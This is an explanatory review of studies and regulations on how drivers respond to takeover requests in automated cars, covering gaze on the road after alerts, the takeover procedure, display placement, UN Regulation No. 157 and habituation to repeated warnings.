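Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied 30 Volvo employees on a ring road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. None was a test driver or developed automated driving. Each had four automated drives of 4 to 6 minutes within about an hour, and could use a phone, a magazine or anything else they had brought.

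Every automated drive ended with a tone and the message "Autopilot ending" on the display behind the steering wheel. Drivers had 6 s to respond, and a shrinking red bar showed the time left. To take over, they held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 s while two turquoise bars on the display moved towards each other. A voice said "Drive the car" only after they had done this.

The researchers noted where drivers were looking in each 0.1 s of video, from 30 s before each request to 30 s after it. They did the same for the participants' manual driving on the same stretches of road.

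| Period or moment | Gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 75.4% |
| Last 30 s of automated driving | 41.2% |
| At the request | 37% |
| 1 s after the request | 8% |
| First 6 s after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 s after the request | 71.3% |

The figures for periods are medians, and those for single moments are shares of all the requests. The request drew most drivers' eyes to the instrument cluster, and one second after it hardly anyone was looking at the road. More than three-quarters of the drivers who were watching the road at the request must have looked away, even if everyone looking at it one second later had been watching it the whole time.

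Drivers looked at the instrument cluster at least twice during the first 6 s in 75% of cases, and exactly once in only 5%. Their gaze behavior reached the level seen in manual driving about 15 s after the request.

First-glance time does not capture this behaviour. If a driver looks up from a phone to the road after 0.8 s and then reads the display from 1 s to 3 s, the first-glance time is only 0.8 s, even though the driver misses most of what happens ahead while reading. The measure also excludes drivers who were already watching the road, and on the ring road these drivers often looked away just when they were about to take control.

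The result also shows that "attention allocation" is ambiguous, because it can mean attention to the alert or to the traffic. A sound that makes a driver turn from a phone to the message has worked as an alert, but it may not make the driver attend to the traffic any sooner.

The experiment can't show how much of this the tone caused, since every request had both a tone and a message. The takeover procedure probably also contributed. Drivers had to find two buttons and hold them down, and the display showed their progress, so they had a practical reason to keep looking at it. A spoken request might have told them what the tone meant without making them look at the display, but the voice came too late to test this.

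Pipkorn and colleagues chose the 15 s boundary by inspecting a graph of all the drivers' gaze, and some drivers will have recovered sooner or later than that. Looks at the mirrors count as looks away from the road ahead in this measure, though a driver who has just taken over may need them. The drivers also had no hazard to find. A stationary car in their lane might have brought their eyes back to the road much sooner, or they might have overlooked it while reading.

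Drivers' activity before the request also matters. Pipkorn and colleagues compare their results with a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues in which drivers were supposed to watch the road during automated driving. When requests came every six minutes, gaze on the road was already about 70% when the automation switched off, 5 s after the request. When requests were instead triggered by the driver looking away for at least 10 s, the figure was 58% at that point and rose to 80% after 15 to 20 s. The Gothenburg drivers, who were free to do other things, were closer to the second group.

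### The order of the response

Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) examined the sequence of drivers' actions in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*. The paper almost certainly describes the same drives, since it also reports on 30 participants who each received four requests, and the five papers in Pipkorn's thesis are based on four experiments. It adds detail to the gaze results but doesn't independently confirm them.

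In 72% of takeovers, drivers looked at the instrument cluster before they put their hands on the wheel, moved a foot to the accelerator and switched off the automation. The order and timing of the actions varied between drivers. Drivers' responses were more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had. All drivers switched off the automation within 10 s.

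*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier test-track experiment that used a stronger alert. Seventeen Volvo employees followed a robot-controlled car while playing a game on a tablet mounted on the dashboard. The request to take back control combined a tone, a message in the instrument cluster and a tug of the seat belt. It came after either 4.5 or 14 minutes of automated driving, and every driver experienced both durations.

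Most drivers again looked at the display before the road, 11 of the 17 after the short drive and 14 after the long one. Unsurprisingly, the tug of the belt did not prevent this, since it gave drivers no more explanation than the tone did. Most had also put their hands on the wheel within 2 s. As in Scharfe and Russwinkel's study, drivers could get physically ready while still finding out what they needed to do.

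| Test-track results | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Drivers who failed at the first attempt | 0 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Mean takeover time without those four drivers | 2.91 s | 3.12 s |

The longer drive seems to have slowed drivers by about 0.6 s, but excluding the four who released the buttons too early removes two-thirds of that difference. These four had reacted to the request and were trying to take over. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers clicked the buttons out of habit, as they would in a car with cruise control, and recommend a simpler procedure. With only the takeover times, a researcher might have attributed the delay to fatigue or slow information processing.

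After taking over, the drivers had to steer between traffic cones that imitated roadworks. The takeover request came 5 to 7 s before the cones became visible and 9 to 11 s before the car reached them. Nobody crashed. After the short automated drive, drivers began to steer 3.37 s before the first cone, and after the long one, 3.19 s before it, compared with 3.01 s when they drove manually throughout. The manual run always came first, so practice may explain why they steered earlier in the later runs. After automation, they also drove slightly faster through the cones, and accelerated and swerved a little harder.

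These drivers did much better than those in simulator emergencies, where the request and the hazard often arrive together. On the track, drivers could finish taking over before they had anything to avoid. The real car and the practice with the cones may also have helped, so the comparison does not prove that the earlier request was responsible.

Pipkorn's thesis reports a starker contrast between kinds of automation. On a test track, a notable number of drivers crashed into an object after very reliable assisted driving, in which they had to supervise the car and received no warning. When an automated system issued a request to take over before the same event, nobody crashed. A request can evidently make a large difference, but the two groups also had different responsibilities, and the request included more than a sound, so the result does not show how well a silent request would have worked.

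### Where to put the visual part of the request

If drivers look for an explanation after hearing a tone, where the explanation appears affects how long they look away from the road. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest using a head-up display but warn that a driver may look towards the road and still see only the message.

In *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance*, Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024) compared three locations for the visual part of a takeover request in a simulator. Thirty students aged 19 to 23 rode at 90 km/h in the middle lane until the car detected a broken-down vehicle 7 s ahead. Every request began with the same pair of short beeps. The visual part appeared on the instrument panel, on a head-up display, or as coloured light in three LED strips around the edge of the driver's view.

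The strips relied on peripheral vision, which picks up movement and large areas of colour well but text and symbols poorly. In the generic version, all three turned red. In the informative version, a red strip on one side meant the lane on that side was unsafe, and a green one meant it was free. If both sides were red, the driver had to brake.

Drivers took over sooner with the strips than with the other two displays, and spent more time looking at the road and less at the request. The head-up display seemed to hold drivers' attention on the message even more than the instrument panel did, an effect Shi and colleagues call an "attention tunnel". Informative requests led to better takeovers than generic ones, and drivers who received them spent less time looking at the mirrors. The Leeds drivers had also checked their mirrors less when a word or beep told them which side was free.

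The beeps were identical, so the differences came from the visual signals. Depending on the visual signal that accompanies them, the same two beeps can draw the driver's eyes to a panel below the windscreen or leave the driver free to look at the road. Drivers on a real road in bright sunshine might find the strips harder to notice than students in front of a 55-inch monitor did.

A head-up display also makes gaze harder to measure, because someone coding video may be unable to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a message in front of it. Forster and colleagues used such a display, so some of what they recorded as first glances at the road may have been glances at the warning.

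### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for takeover requests in Level 3 cars, which it calls "transition demands". It applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

| Time from the start of the request | Requirement |
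|---|---|
| Immediately | A visual signal, plus a sound, a vibration or both |
| After 4 s at the latest | A vibration, unless the car is stationary, and an escalated warning until the request ends |
| After 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop |

Sound is therefore optional at the start of a request. A manufacturer may combine a symbol with a vibrating seat, as long as the car makes a sound when the automation switches off. Any sound must be "loud and clear", but the regulation does not specify beeps or speech. The visual instruction must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and may add text. When the request begins, the car must also stop any film or game on its built-in screens.

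The car must keep driving during the request. It may start the stopping manoeuvre before 10 s have passed only if the vehicle or its automation has a severe failure. If a problem is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. It must issue the request for an unexpected problem as soon as it detects the problem.

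In many simulator experiments, the car hits an obstacle after 5 to 7 s unless the driver intervenes. The regulation instead requires the automation itself to brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. At 130 km/h, it also requires sensors with a forward range of at least 150 m, which the car covers in little more than 4 s. Under these rules, a sound that speeds up the driver's reaction by half a second is less likely to prevent a crash, and it matters more whether the driver is watching the road when the automation switches off.

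The regulation refers to where drivers look, but not as a condition for every takeover. During a request, the automation may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A gaze mainly on the road ahead, a gaze at the rear-view mirrors, or head movements directed mainly towards driving can each confirm this, and the car must detect at least one of them. How hard a driver has to steer to override the automation also depends on these criteria.

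A driver can instead switch off the automation with its buttons, and the rules for that method do not mention gaze. They require a deliberate action and some assurance that the driver has control of the steering, which manufacturers can provide by placing the buttons on the wheel. The drivers in Gothenburg took over this way, often after looking at the display several times. The regulation names the instrument cluster as a suitable place for the signal that changes when a takeover request begins.

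Before a request, the car must check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the last 30 s. The driver does not have to be watching the road, so someone who is awake and reading a phone can meet this condition. EU rules on distraction warnings, in a document from the Council of the EU, instead require the car to monitor whether the driver's gaze falls within specified areas.

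These requirements come from the version of Regulation No. 157 that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, describes four later supplements on matters such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. None of the descriptions mentions a change to the request signal. Further amendments go to a vote in March 2027, including one that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, concerns cars that cross from one territory to another.

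UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the UN forum for vehicle standards approved a broader regulation, which sets common safety requirements for automated driving systems. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, which becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object. An amendment to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), corrects a passage about gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task, which could include the mirrors as well as the road.

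### Repeated use, false alarms and annoyance

Owners may hear the same request hundreds of times, while participants in experiments usually hear it only a few times. In the first 6 s after each of the four requests on the ring road, drivers' median share of gaze on the road was between 35% and 37%, so they did not learn to look at the display less. They looked at the road 56.5% of the time before the first request and between 25% and 34% of the time before the later ones. This drop was not statistically significant, because some drivers watched the road almost constantly and others hardly at all.

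With longer use, drivers who have learned what the tone means may no longer need to read the message and could look straight at the road. But they may also come to trust the car and watch the road less before the request. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study by Metz and colleagues in which this happened over six sessions on different days. They call for a similar study in everyday driving, since four requests within an hour cannot show which effect is stronger.

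People can habituate to a signal, responding less the more often they hear it. This is a particular risk when the signal is rarely caused by a problem on the road. Regulation No. 157 requires a takeover request in several such cases, including when the driver unbuckles the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second, operates the indicator or presses a pedal firmly enough. The car must also warn the driver when it cannot confirm that they are available, and issue a request if the warning lasts 15 s. A driver might therefore receive warnings while wide awake if the camera cannot see their face properly.

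Some of these requests are justified, since a driver without a seat belt is not ready to take over. But to the driver, they may sound the same as a request before roadworks. If most requests concern the belt or the indicator, drivers could learn to check the display for the reason first. A different sound or a short spoken reason for each kind of request might prevent this, but the Gothenburg experiments used only one kind.

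The regulation requires a flashing status symbol to flash slowly so that it does not alarm the driver unreasonably. But it also requires sound alerts to be loud and clear, which makes them more likely to annoy. Drivers who dislike a sound may also respond quickly just to make it stop, in which case a short takeover time would be poor evidence that they understood the situation.

Some evidence about where drivers look comes from cars already on sale, mostly Level 2 cars, which have separate rules under *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in which 4% of looks away from the road lasted longer than 2 s. The figure was 14.5% in a test-track study of assisted driving and 38% in the automated drives in Gothenburg. Some drivers on the test track looked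 away for up to 40 s when the car gave no reminders, although they were supposed to be supervising it.

Such inattention can lead to crashes, as reports by US crash investigators from 2017 to 2019 show. Pipkorn notes that when the assistance failed to avoid a hazard, the drivers in these crashes had typically not been engaged in driving, for example because their hands had been off the wheel for a long time. The crashes are weak evidence of how well reminders work in general, because investigators do not study the many drives in which a driver heard a reminder, looked up and did not crash.

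Level 3 cars could provide more representative data. Regulation No. 157 requires them to record every request, the reason for it and how the driver switched off the automation. According to a footnote, 2,500 time-stamped entries correspond to about six months of use. With records from many cars, researchers could learn how often owners receive requests, how many of those are unrelated to the road, and whether responses slow down over the months.

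The recorder would be less useful for measuring a sound's effect. It stores times in whole seconds with an error of up to 1 s, so researchers couldn't detect a gain of 0.4 s from a single record, though they might from averages over thousands of takeovers. The recorder also isn't required to log when the driver looked up or first touched the wheel. Researchers would also need video or eye tracking to separate attention from information processing in cars on the road.
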